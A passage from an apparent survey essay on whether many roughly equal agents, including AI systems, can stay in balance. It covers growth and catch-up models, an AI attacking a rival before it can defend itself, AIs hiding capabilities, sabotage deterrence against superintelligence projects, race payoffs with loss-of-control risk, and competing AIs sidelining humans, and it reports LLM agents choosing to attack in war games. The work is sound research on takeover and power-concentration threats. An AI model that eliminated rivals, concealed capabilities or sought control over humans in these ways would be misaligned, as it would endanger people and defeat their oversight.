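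But the argument depends on how fast holdings grow. If they doubled or tripled every month instead of every year, the nine would have 5.4 months to notice the danger, agree on a plan and carry it out. They would also face the problem from the coalition models, where partners hesitate to remove the strongest agent if one of them would then dominate the rest. And an AI agent might avoid some of the internal rivalry and poor communication that make very large human organisations inefficient, which would remove one of the usual limits on a leader's growth.

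### When an economic lead becomes permanent

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) of the research organisation RAND modelled when an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI) would fade and when it would keep growing. AGI here means AI that can replace human labour in any task. The model has two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Some versions also track their capital.

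Left alone, each gap shrinks as the follower imitates and invests. But the gaps can also feed one another. Using AI more widely generates data and experience that improve it, and better AI is worth using more widely. If hardware is plentiful and neither gap feeds itself, the lead grows when

(learning from use) × (use encouraged by quality) > (catch-up rate in quality) × (catch-up rate in use)

Suppose the leader is 10 percent ahead in both quality and use, and each gap would close at a rate of 0.2 a year on its own. If both feedbacks have a strength of 0.1, the lead falls to about 6 percent after five years. If both have a strength of 0.9, the leader is 23 times ahead on each measure by then. Sytsma calls the second case a development flywheel. It can happen without AI that improves itself, and even while the follower keeps learning from the leader.

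When hardware is scarce, the leader can't use as much AI as it would like, which slows the flywheel. But it can spend its extra income on more hardware. The lead then grows if this reinvestment, combined with learning from use, outpaces the follower's efforts to catch up. Three of Sytsma's illustrative scenarios show the difference:

| Scenario | Product of feedbacks | Product of catch-up rates | Lead if hardware is plentiful | Lead if hardware is scarce |
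| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling wall | 0.005 | 0.0625 | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Stable gap | 0.08 | 0.0225 | Grows | Shrinks very slowly |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 | 0.04 | Grows | Grows |

In the "stable gap" scenario, only a shortage of hardware prevents the lead from growing ever larger. Even with that shortage, the lead would take about 30 years to halve under the model's equations. If the feedback between quality and use is strong enough to make the lead grow, slow capital markets only delay that growth.

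Better AI could also directly speed up the development of still better AI, so that the quality gap contributes to its own growth. This route is closer to the traditional idea of an intelligence explosion. Sytsma lets the gap grow at up to 0.5 a year, based on estimates that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times faster. That figure also assumes that half of software progress matters for quality and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. If only a twentieth stayed with the leader, the same calculation would give about 0.1.

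The evidence for catch-up is better, though it comes from older technologies. Economists usually assume that research capital loses about 15 percent of its value a year, which would halve a technology gap in four to five years. Smartphones took four years to go from 10 to 50 percent of users. Closing a hardware gap takes as long as building the facilities, which Sytsma estimates at 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. AI software has improved much faster, by the equivalent of doubling the available computing power about every six months. A follower a few years behind in hardware could therefore have a lot to catch up on.

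Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values and concluded that lasting dominance is a robust possibility but not inevitable. However, the frequency of dominance in these simulations is weak evidence of its real probability, because it depends on the ranges the values are drawn from. Sytsma draws both feedbacks from between 0 and 1, and says that nothing in past experience indicates their true size. Even with the fastest catch-up rates the simulations allow, about 65 percent of random pairs of feedbacks would make the lead grow if hardware were plentiful. With a range of 0 to 0.3, no pair would, because the product of the two feedbacks could not exceed 0.09, and it would have to exceed the product of the catch-up rates, which is 0.108.

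The model is scale invariant because it includes only proportional gaps between the blocs. It leaves out war, AI systems that escape control, and any third bloc that could join forces with the follower. In the model, a follower can achieve much more by acting while the gap is small than by acting later, and it has a better chance against a flywheel than against an intelligence explosion.

### Attacking before the rival can defend

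A leader that is willing to attack doesn't have to wait for its economy to pull ahead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this with three lengths of time: how long an attack takes to prepare and carry out, how long a defence takes, and how far the second AI lags behind the first. The first AI eliminates its rival if

attack time < lag + defence time

If the lag is 60 days, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3, the leader attacks long before its rival is ready, and only one AI survives. If the lag is 15 days and an attack takes 30, with defence still taking 3, the rival's defence is in place after 18 days, and both survive. The leader also wins whenever defending takes longer than attacking, however small the lag. The authors think defending is fairly likely to take longer at first, because research on cybersecurity suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides have invested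 little.

The time an AI needs to become capable of attacking doesn't matter in this model, because it delays both sides equally. Bostrom argued that the shape of AI progress matters. In his example, progress takes nine months to reach a crossover point and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover. In the basic model, the leader's extra capability gives it no advantage, because only timing determines whether an attack succeeds. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of progress would matter if the chance of success depended on capability, as in the ratio and difference forms.

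They expect a larger number of rivals to help preserve a balance of power. An aspiring winner has to defeat every rival, divide its effort among them, and defend itself against more potential attackers. Attacking looks even riskier if it doesn't know whether it is in the lead. More projects also mean shorter lags, because they fill in the gaps between the leader and the rest.

Suppose a leader has an independent 90 percent chance of defeating each rival. If it has nine rivals, its chance of defeating them all is only 39 percent. If defeating every rival is worth 100, peace 50 and failure 0, the leader attacks a single rival but stays at peace with nine.

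This conclusion depends on what peace is worth. If ten agents at peace each get a tenth of everything, peace is worth 10 to the leader instead of 50, so the leader attacks all nine others for a 39 percent chance of getting 100. The leader's chances against each agent may also not be independent. If all ten run on similar software, a flaw that lets the leader into one system may let it into all of them. Having more agents therefore protects the balance only if attacks are hard to repeat and coexistence is worth a lot to each agent, for example because they gain from trade.

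The model also assumes that agents don't bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this assumption by arguing that AIs could hide their capabilities and would have trouble making credible promises. A weaker AI that gave the leader resources in exchange for being left alone would make the leader stronger and still have reason to fear it. They say several agents would be more likely to survive if trade gave the leader a continuing reason to keep its word.

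### Values that favour expansion

Even if no agent starts with a technological advantage, some may grow faster than others because of what they want. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made this argument in a July 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete. He assumed that AI systems do what their owners want, so the contest is between the owners' values. He also set aside races and wars that leave everyone worse off, because all sides have a reason to coordinate to prevent them.

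Carlsmith was concerned that the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. This is the assumption that agents with good values can match any strategy for gaining influence. They can match an AI that wants paperclips, since both want to gather resources now and use them later. But some agents might want only to expand and consume as fast as possible. Carlsmith called them locusts, though he came to regret the word. On reaching a new galaxy, a locust might burn all of it to travel 1 percent faster to the next. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy couldn't copy this without destroying what it came for. The two couldn't agree to slow down either, because the locust prefers things as they are.

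How much a 1 percent advantage matters depends on how the agents divide space. If they set out in different directions and never meet, travelling 1 percent faster gives an agent about 3 percent more volume. If they set out together for the same galaxies and the first to arrive keeps each one, the faster agent gets them all, however small its lead.

Smaller differences in spending can also compound. Suppose an agent that reinvests everything doubles its holdings every year, while the rest of the world spends a tenth of each year's gain on things it values and so grows by a factor of only 1.9. Starting from 1 percent, the first agent has more than everyone else combined after about 90 years. A patient majority could put off its spending, but might have to keep doing so for as long as the competition lasted. Carlsmith thought caution could similarly be a handicap. An agent that doesn't stop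 to ask whether a strategy causes suffering may act sooner than one that does, even if it would regret the strategy on reflection.

The obvious remedy is to stop anyone from creating such agents, or to limit how fast they can expand. Carlsmith thought the best futures would probably require this, but he found the prospect frightening because it would take much foresight and central control, which could bring tyranny or stagnation. The pressure would also be hard to eliminate, since any agent that came to value growth a little more for its own sake might gain a small advantage.

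One questioner suggested banning only locusts and allowing all other values. Carlsmith agreed that this would make the problem easier if the dangerous range of values was narrow. Another questioner said that bad values can have handicaps too. Carlsmith conceded that his argument was slightly unfair, because he could pick whichever rival values had the advantage, while real competition might never produce them. He also doubted that values have a single ranking by competitiveness. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, and which values are most competitive may also depend on the setting.

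A third objection was that markets reward those who give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve agents in proportion to what they can pay. If most of the wealth belonged to agents with no interest in conscious life, an efficient market would supply very little of it.

A commenter on the published version of Carlsmith's talk disputed how much is at stake. The commenter put the chance that defenders have the advantage in space at about 80 percent, in which case locusts couldn't take what others already held. On that estimate, leaving locusts completely alone would reduce the future's expected value by about 20 percent. The commenter thought that, without serious safeguards, a rush to launch space probes could destroy about as much value as locusts, partly because it could disadvantage agents that wanted time to think. Defence protects only what an agent has already claimed,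 so equal agents could still end up with very unequal shares if some set out earlier than others.

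## When the absolute scale of power changes the outcome (2019 to 2026)

Equality can end because one agent pulls ahead. But ten agents that grow at exactly the same pace can also move from safety into danger, or out of it, because some things don't grow with them, such as the number of flaws in a program, the length of a border, and the amount of damage a society can survive.

### How attack and defence change with scale

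Security scholars often express the balance between attack and defence as a ratio. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that using a single ratio assumes scale invariance, meaning that $6 million would overcome $2 million of defences. They ask how an attacker's success changes as both sides invest more.

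Their model of cyberattacks deals with zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. Suppose a program has 10 flaws, both sides search at random, and each unit of effort finds one flaw. If the attacker puts in A units and the defender D, neither more than 10, the attacker can expect A × (10 − D) / 10 zero days.

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero days |
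| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

The two sides are equal in every row, so both the ratio form and the difference form would give each side a 50 percent chance. In this model, growth helps the attacker until each side puts in 5 units, and after that it helps the defender.

With ten agents, each may have to defend itself against the other nine. If all ten put in the same effort and search independently, the number of zero days that at least one attacker holds peaks at about 7, when each agent puts in about 2.3 units. Growth in effort therefore starts to favour the defender at a lower level than it does with a single attacker, but the defender is more exposed at every level of effort until it has found all ten flaws.

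Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of invasions. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, each with room for 1,000 soldiers per side, and each defender can stop two attackers. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. If each side has 1,000 soldiers, the attacker sends them all to one point, meets 100 defenders, and gets 800 soldiers through. With 3,000 each, it attacks three points and gets 1,200 through. With 5,000 each, every point has 500 defenders, and nobody gets through.

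Their historical example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. The line didn't cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap. They think the defence would plausibly have done notably better if both countries had had twice the resources.

The pattern appears whenever four conditions hold. First, a fully defended point must be safe. Second, with enough investment, the defender must be able to defend every point fully. Third, at some lower level of investment, the attacker must be able to exploit a gap. Fourth, the attack as a whole must achieve something if it succeeds at any point, and fail if it fails at every point.

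Missiles fired at a ship probably don't meet the second condition, because defensive missiles would get in one another's way long before they filled the sky. Suppose each defensive missile has an 80 percent chance of stopping the one it is aimed at, and every missile that gets through hits the ship. With ten missiles on each side, an average of 2 hit the ship, but with 1,000 on each side, 200 do. A ship that can survive five hits would probably survive the smaller attack but certainly not the larger one. Drone swarms may or may not meet the condition, since defending drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

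AI tools that look for software flaws increase the effort of both sides. In the cyberattack model, they would help attackers at first, then defenders once the tools found most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. Both sides' tools might also find the same flaws, which would favour defenders from the start. If two equal sides always found identical flaws, the attacker would never have a zero day, meaning a flaw the defender doesn't know about.

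If growth gradually shifted the balance from attack to defence, states could become worse off before they became better off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because keeping the peace then takes few weapons. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because deterring an attack takes a lot of weapons and any war is large. A large offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars are smaller and quicker.

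### Deterrence as a threshold

An agent that is sure to win a fight may still avoid it if it would lose too much in the process. Suppose an attacker gains 10 units and the victim manages to retaliate half the time. If the attacker loses L units when the victim retaliates, the attack is worth 10 − 0.5L on average, so any loss above 20 units deters it. In general, to deter an attack, the loss from retaliation has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of retaliation.

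This condition doesn't depend on the attacker's strength. An agent with a hundred times as many weapons as its victim has the same reason to hold back, unless the extra weapons make retaliation less likely or less damaging. The threshold also depends on whether the attacker still gets the prize if the victim retaliates. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a nuclear first strike that gains nothing if it fails to prevent retaliation. In that case, a loss above 10 is enough to deter the attacker.

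If each of ten agents can inflict a loss of 3 units, none of them can deter an attack that gains 10. If their weapons become ten times as destructive and the prize stays the same, all of them can deter it. If the prize also grows tenfold, their weapons are as inadequate as before. So when all the agents' power grows equally, it produces deterrence only if destructive power grows faster than the prize.

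Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, apply deterrence to states trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that tries to gain sole control of such AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and eventually attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

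The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that rivals would act before the project succeeded instead of retaliating afterwards. They argue that this is feasible because data centres are large, emit too much heat to hide easily underground, and depend on fragile supply chains. A state far behind in AI could then restrain the leader, provided it had the absolute power to disable a data centre.

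In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. If a project costs 20 units and is worth 100 if it succeeds, sabotage has to work more than 80 percent of the time to make it unprofitable. But developers can restart training from a saved version, and Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. MIRI concludes that rivals would have to threaten broader punishment, which carries a much greater risk of war.

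Having more rivals makes sabotage more likely to succeed. If each of nine rivals has an independent 20 percent chance of stopping the project, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will succeed. But each might prefer to leave the attack, and the risk of starting a war, to one of the others.

Even reliable sabotage may not deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argued that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or its rivals stop it, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still force the state to spend heavily on protection, steer it away from the most dangerous methods, and expose its intentions if it refused to negotiate. These are reasons to think sabotage would be useful to rivals, but in giving them Hendrycks and Khoja concede much of the point about deterrence.

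The other main dispute is about what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as one red line. MIRI objects that a state could approach this line gradually without ever clearly crossing it. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that rivals would have trouble seeing how far a project had got. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that it could be hard to tell who had carried out an attack.

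Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it, and that vague red lines can work. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would lead to a military response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. MIRI would prefer earlier and more visible limits, on manufacturing advanced chips or concentrating computing power.

Growth may eventually undermine this kind of deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) expect it to be temporary because hardware and algorithms will keep improving. The fewer chips a dangerous project needs, the harder it is for rivals to find and disable them. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope only that deterrence will last some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

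### A catastrophe that everyone shares

Some accidents would harm everyone, unlike retaliation, which harms a particular attacker. If each of ten agents has an independent 1 percent chance per year of causing such a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent a year. Over ten years it is 63 percent. The agents' relative power doesn't affect these figures, which depend only on how many agents could cause the catastrophe and how careful each one is.

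A shared risk doesn't always give each agent enough reason to avoid it. Suppose each agent gains 1 unit a year from the risky activity and would lose 50 in a catastrophe. If all ten stopped, each would give up 1 unit and avoid an expected loss of 4.8. But an agent that stops alone lowers the total risk by at most one percentage point, and its own expected loss by at most 0.5, so each continues whatever the others do. If each agent would lose 200 units in a catastrophe, each would stop even if the other nine continued.

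*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out a similar condition for two states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so nothing goes wrong if it wins. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both states.

Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe costs each state C. The difference form gives each state's chance of winning, and racing adds 0.15 to a state's capability. When the states are equally capable, W is 1 and the model's uncertainty parameter is 0.1, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 percent of the time. The payoffs are then:

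| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Each gets if both pause | Lone racer gets | Its pausing rival gets | Each gets if both race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

If C is 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. If C is 5, each state does best by doing the same as the other, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. If C is 10, each pauses even if the other races. A state pauses if its rival does when C is above 1.59, and pauses whatever its rival does when C is above 8.86.

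Both thresholds fall if winning matters less or the outcome of the race is less certain. Doubling the uncertainty parameter to 0.2 lowers them to 0.76 and 2.16, much as uncertainty about who would win made peace easier in Ewerhart's contests. A gap in capability can lead the two states to choose differently. For example, if C is 2 and one state would win 88 percent of the time when both race or both pause, that state pauses whatever its rival does, but the rival races because that is its best chance of catching up.

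Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain, and extending their formulas to ten equal states supports this. Each state has a 10 percent chance of winning if all ten pause, but a 33 percent chance if it alone races. The thresholds rise to about 3.7 and 16.8, so a catastrophe has to be roughly twice as bad to have the same effect as with two states.

They also argue that states increasingly believe a catastrophe would do great harm, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the new government institutes for AI safety. That is evidence of growing concern, but it doesn't show how governments weigh a catastrophe against losing the race. The 15 percent risk is a rough estimate from expert surveys.

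Tan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the size of a shared catastrophe makes no difference to the decision to race. Suppose the first agent to deploy an advanced AI loses 10 units by doing so, and the AI has a one-half probability of being safe. If it is safe, the first agent wins 100 and the other wins nothing. If it is unsafe, a catastrophe follows and both lose 1,000. The first agent can expect 50 − 500 − 10, or −460, and the other −500, so deploying first is better by 40 units. If each lost 2,000 in a catastrophe instead, both would expect 500 less and the difference would still be 40.

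In this example, an agent prefers leading to following whenever the prize is above 20, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 1,020. Tan calls the range between 20 and 1,020 the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. An agent that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has more reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AI has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50 percent chance, the prospect of losing 1,000 units in a catastrophe adds 100 units to the value of going first.

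The cancellation depends on comparing the leader with a follower whose rival deploys anyway. If neither agent deployed, both would get 0, far better than −460. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses might still win and make the outcome safe, so its restraint reduces the risk. In Tan's model, standing aside doesn't reduce the risk. Tan defends this assumption as a description of a race already under way. Even in such a race, sharing the prize would help. In this example, if the follower were sure of getting 40 percent of the prize, the leader would have no advantage.

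Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that watch and respond to each other over time instead of making a single decision. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop its AI, from 0 to a maximum speed of 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β.

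Suppose the disaster rate is constant whenever either firm is ahead of safety research. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). Slowing down together is therefore worthwhile only if the disaster rate is at least that high. A firm whose rival always races gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, by slowing down, because it also falls behind its rival. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

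| Disaster rate | What the firms can sustain |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but not lasting restraint |
| 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or restraint |
| Above 1 | Restraint, but not an all-out race |

A rate of 0.5 means a 39 percent chance of disaster in one unit of time, which is high because profits in this example also grow very fast. In Tan's model, the loss from a shared catastrophe does not affect the decision to race. Here, the profits that a disaster would end do affect that decision, because the leading firm can lower the risk by slowing down, and its rival may also slow down after catching up. If safety research speeds up to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Secrecy works against restraint because a firm that can hide its progress until deployment can build a larger lead before its rival responds. At intermediate risks, restraint may then last only if the delay is short.

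### Wants that level off

Growth can also remove a reason to fight by giving agents enough. This happened in Hirshleifer's model of anarchy, where agents needed a fixed minimum to survive, and it can happen among agents that are already rich if their wants level off. In Forethought's model of space resources, easygoers care mainly about the Milky Way, while rivals value every extra galaxy as much as the last. A third group, "bodhisattvas", want as much of the universe as possible to be full of flourishing beings. Like rivals, they never have enough, and the two groups can't share galaxies because they want to use them differently.

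Suppose eight of ten equal agents are easygoers who want 50 units of power each and no more, one is a bodhisattva and one is a rival. With 100 units in all, each agent has 10 and nobody is satisfied. With 100,000 units, the easygoers need only 400 between them. If they don't compete for the rest, the other two can have 49,800 each. An easygoer's share no longer matters to it, because it would get its 50 units whether it started with 2 percent of all power or 20 percent.

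The share still matters to the other two. Forethought treats the bodhisattvas' values as correct and measures the value of the future by their share of the distant resources, B / (R + B), where B and R are the numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals. With one of each, the future has half of its possible value. A second rival would reduce this to a third, however large the universe is.

Agents whose wants never level off can still gain from a deal if they all care a little about the same thing. Suppose each of ten agents values a unit spent on a shared project at 0.2 of a unit spent on its own goals. If all ten contribute one unit, each gets 2 units of value. With four agents, each would get 0.8, which is less than it contributed, so the deal would fail. In Forethought's model, the number of agents must be at least 1 divided by the value each places on a unit spent on the shared project.

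Satisfying most agents doesn't help if one of the others wants to destroy everything and is able to. Forethought adds such "destroyers" to the model and assumes that a single one reduces the value of the future to zero, whatever its share of resources. If one person in a million is a destroyer, a random group of 10,000 people has a 1 percent chance of including at least one, and a random group of a million has a 63 percent chance.

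If the model includes destroyers, Forethought estimates that increasing the number of people who hold power improves the future up to about 10,000 people and makes it worse after that. Without destroyers, the benefits continue up to about a million people, because a larger group is more likely to include a bodhisattva. These estimates rest on guesses about how common each kind of person is. Forethought also thinks it rather unlikely that one agent could destroy so much, since others would probably anticipate the danger. An agent with that ability might not want to use it, but could make the kind of threat that lets a small minority demand half of everything in Christiano's argument.

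### What a balance leaves to weaker parties

A balance among strong agents protects them from one another, but it may do little for anyone else. Suppose humanity as a whole and each of ten AI agents start with 10 units of power, and the AI agents then grow a thousandfold while humanity doesn't. The AI agents are still equal to one another, but humanity's share of the total has fallen from 9.1 percent to 0.01 percent.

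In Niou and colleagues' model of majority coalitions, even such a tiny share can be enough to keep humans safe. Any five of the AI agents hold 50,000 of the 100,010 units, just short of a majority, and adding the humans' 10 units would give them a majority. But if there were eleven AI agents, any six would have a majority on their own, and no group would ever need the humans. Small differences in power between the AI agents would usually have the same effect. Humans' safety would then have to come from something other than the balance of power, such as laws, the AI agents' goals, or an ability to impose losses large enough to deter an attack.

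Carlsmith argued in his 2022 work on power-seeking AI that a world with many AI systems of comparable power can still leave humans out. Competition between the systems doesn't prevent this if humans aren't among the competitors and none of the systems needs them.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports a more hopeful result for people who still make the decisions. It studies a user who consults several AI providers, each with goals that differ from hers. In one example, a doctor consults medical AIs sponsored by drug companies. Each company prefers patients to get well, other things being equal, but also wants the doctor to prescribe its drug.

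Suppose two companies each sell a drug, and the first company's drug is better for a particular patient. Each company gains 0.2 if the doctor prescribes its drug and loses 0.2 if she prescribes the other.

| Drug prescribed | Patient's health | First company's payoff | Second company's payoff | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First company's | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Second company's | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

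The second company wants the doctor to choose the worse drug. But the companies' biases cancel out, so their average payoff equals the patient's health. If the doctor were about to choose the worse drug, the first company would gain by telling her the truth.

The theorem generalises this example. It assumes that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs, plus a constant, stays within ε of the user's payoff for every action and state of the world. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. It also assumes that the user would make the same decisions whichever provider offered her the most helpful possible AI. This holds, for example, if such an AI could tell her which action is best. In any Nash equilibrium between the providers, the user then gets at least what a perfectly aligned AI would have given her, minus 2ε.

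In equilibrium, no provider can gain by switching on its own to the AI that would serve the user best, so the weighted average of the providers' gains can't be positive either. The weighted average of their payoffs is within ε of the user's payoff both before and after a switch, so the user can't be missing out on more than 2ε.

Collina and colleagues also tested whether a mixture of imperfect AIs can match a person's values better than any one of them. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, using one prompt to represent the person and up to 100 rewordings of it to represent the AIs. The best weighted average of the rewordings' judgments was substantially closer to the original prompt's judgments than those of the best single rewording. A similar test with people's film ratings had the same result. Because the rewordings all came from one prompt, though, the ethics test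 provides little evidence about AIs with seriously conflicting goals.

The assumption is most likely to fail when the providers want the same thing. Suppose each company still gains 0.2 from its own drug but loses nothing if the doctor prescribes another, and exercise would sometimes be better than any drug. With two companies, the average payoff favours drugs over exercise by 0.1. The smallest possible ε is 0.05, so the doctor could lose up to 0.1. With ten companies, each selling a different drug, the possible loss falls to 0.02. But if every company gains 0.2 whenever the doctor prescribes any drug, the possible loss is 0.2 however many companies there are.

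Something similar could happen to humans among many AI systems. If the systems want people to do different things, each has a reason to expose the others' deceptions, but adding more systems doesn't help if they all want people to hand over control. The theorem also assumes that the user makes every decision and that the providers can influence her only through what they tell her. It doesn't protect her against agents that can act without her consent, which is the situation Carlsmith described.

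## What experiments with language-model agents show (2025 and 2026)

Most of the results so far come from theory, or from the behaviour of people, states and firms. Since 2025, researchers have also had language models play similar games and counted how often they attack, cooperate or gain an advantage over one another. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing how many agents can stay at peace with one another.

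### War among two and three agents

In Chupilkin's game, each agent chooses in every period between attacking and doing nothing. The game runs for up to ten periods but ends as soon as anyone attacks. The prompt ranks the outcomes without giving them numerical values: attacking alone is best, then peace, then a war in which everyone attacks, then doing nothing while someone else attacks. A single period is a prisoner's dilemma. Keeping the peace can still be the better choice if an agent expects many more peaceful periods, but the prompt omits both how long the game will last and how many peaceful periods are worth one successful attack.

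Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini) each played 20 games of every version, always against copies of themselves.

| Version | Games that ended in war | Wars with one attacker | Wars with several |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 25 | 27 |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81.3% | 14 | 51 |
| Two agents, told there are ten periods | 100% | 28 | 52 |
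| Two agents, public messages | 42.5% | 27 | 7 |

Peace breaks down when agents know which period is the last, because an agent has nothing to lose by attacking then. If both agents expect an attack in the last period, period ten, they have no reason to hold back in period nine, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. Several models wrote out this argument before attacking, and 60 of the 80 wars began in the first period.

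Allowing messages reduced wars, almost entirely because of the prospect of talking rather than what the agents said. Agents could read each other's messages only from the following period on, and 33 of the 34 wars in the version with messages began in the first period, before anyone had read anything. Without messages, 51 games had a first-period war. One GPT-5 agent proposed that either side should announce an attack a round in advance, but the first period had already passed by then.

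### Whether the third agent changed anyone's behaviour

In Chupilkin's experiment, war broke out in 65 percent of games with two agents and 81.3 percent of games with three. One attacker is enough to start a war, so adding a third agent would raise the war rate even if each agent were as peaceful as before. Two agents stayed at peace in 35 percent of games, so if they chose independently, each held back with probability √0.35, or about 0.59. Three such agents would all hold back 21 percent of the time, which gives a war rate of 79 percent. This is close to the observed rate, so on this calculation the increase comes almost entirely from having one more agent that could attack.

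But the calculation pools four models that behaved very differently. Here is the same check for each model separately:

| Model | Wars in 20 two-agent games | Expected in 20 three-agent games if nothing changes | Found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 19 | 19.8 | 20 |
| Gemini | 18 | 19.4 | 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 15 | 17.5 | 19 |
| Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The expected total is now about 57 wars in 80 games (71 percent), compared with the 65 wars that took place. Most of the excess comes from Sonnet, since GPT-5 and Gemini could not have fought much more often. Sonnet's result is weaker evidence than it seems, because its true rate of war in two-agent games may be above zero even though it fought no wars in 20 of them. A model that fought in 14 percent of two-agent games would have no wars in 20 games about 5 percent of the time, and three copies of it would be expected to fight in four games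 out of 20.

The number of attackers is more informative. Chupilkin reports that 78.5 percent of three-agent wars had several attackers, up from 51.9 percent with two agents, and concludes that a third agent makes broad escalation more likely. Most of that rise would have happened anyway. If each model's agents had kept attacking at their two-agent rate, about 75 percent of three-agent wars would have had several attackers, simply because three agents form three pairs. (The same method puts the number of two-agent wars with two attackers at 26, and there were 27, so treating the choices as independent within each model seems reasonable.)

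The method underpredicts how often all three agents attacked. It predicts about 18 such wars, but there were 33. The average agent attacked in 49 percent of two-agent games and 62 percent of three-agent games. This change in behaviour is probably too large to be chance, and the war rate alone doesn't reveal it.

A plausible reason is that an agent with two rivals has more to fear. If each rival attacks 49 percent of the time, at least one of the two attacks 74 percent of the time. Precautionary arguments made up 34 percent of the agents' private reasoning in games with three agents and 28 percent in games with two. The result fits better with theories in which having more agents worsens rivalry than with theories in which it eases rivalry, but the game has no trade, growth or alliances, so it doesn't test the mechanism behind either.

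It also doesn't test relative power, because all its agents were equally strong, ran on the same model, and held no resources that could be multiplied. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four copies of a model share a resource for twelve rounds, but they differ in turn order and in their right to extract from it. Cooperation among equals was fragile and didn't carry over to the unequal groups.

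The best evidence on groups much larger than three comes from *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Three models wrote strategies as computer code, some selfish and some meant to serve the group, and simulated users then copied whichever kind earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up with little. This is partly due to the rules of the games. In one game, each contribution doubles in value and the whole group shares it equally, so a contributor gets back half of what it gave in a group of four, but only a thirty-second in a group of 64.

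### When one side gets a better model

To separate the effects of relative and absolute power, an experiment with two sides needs four pairings: both sides weak, both strong, only the first strong, and only the second strong.

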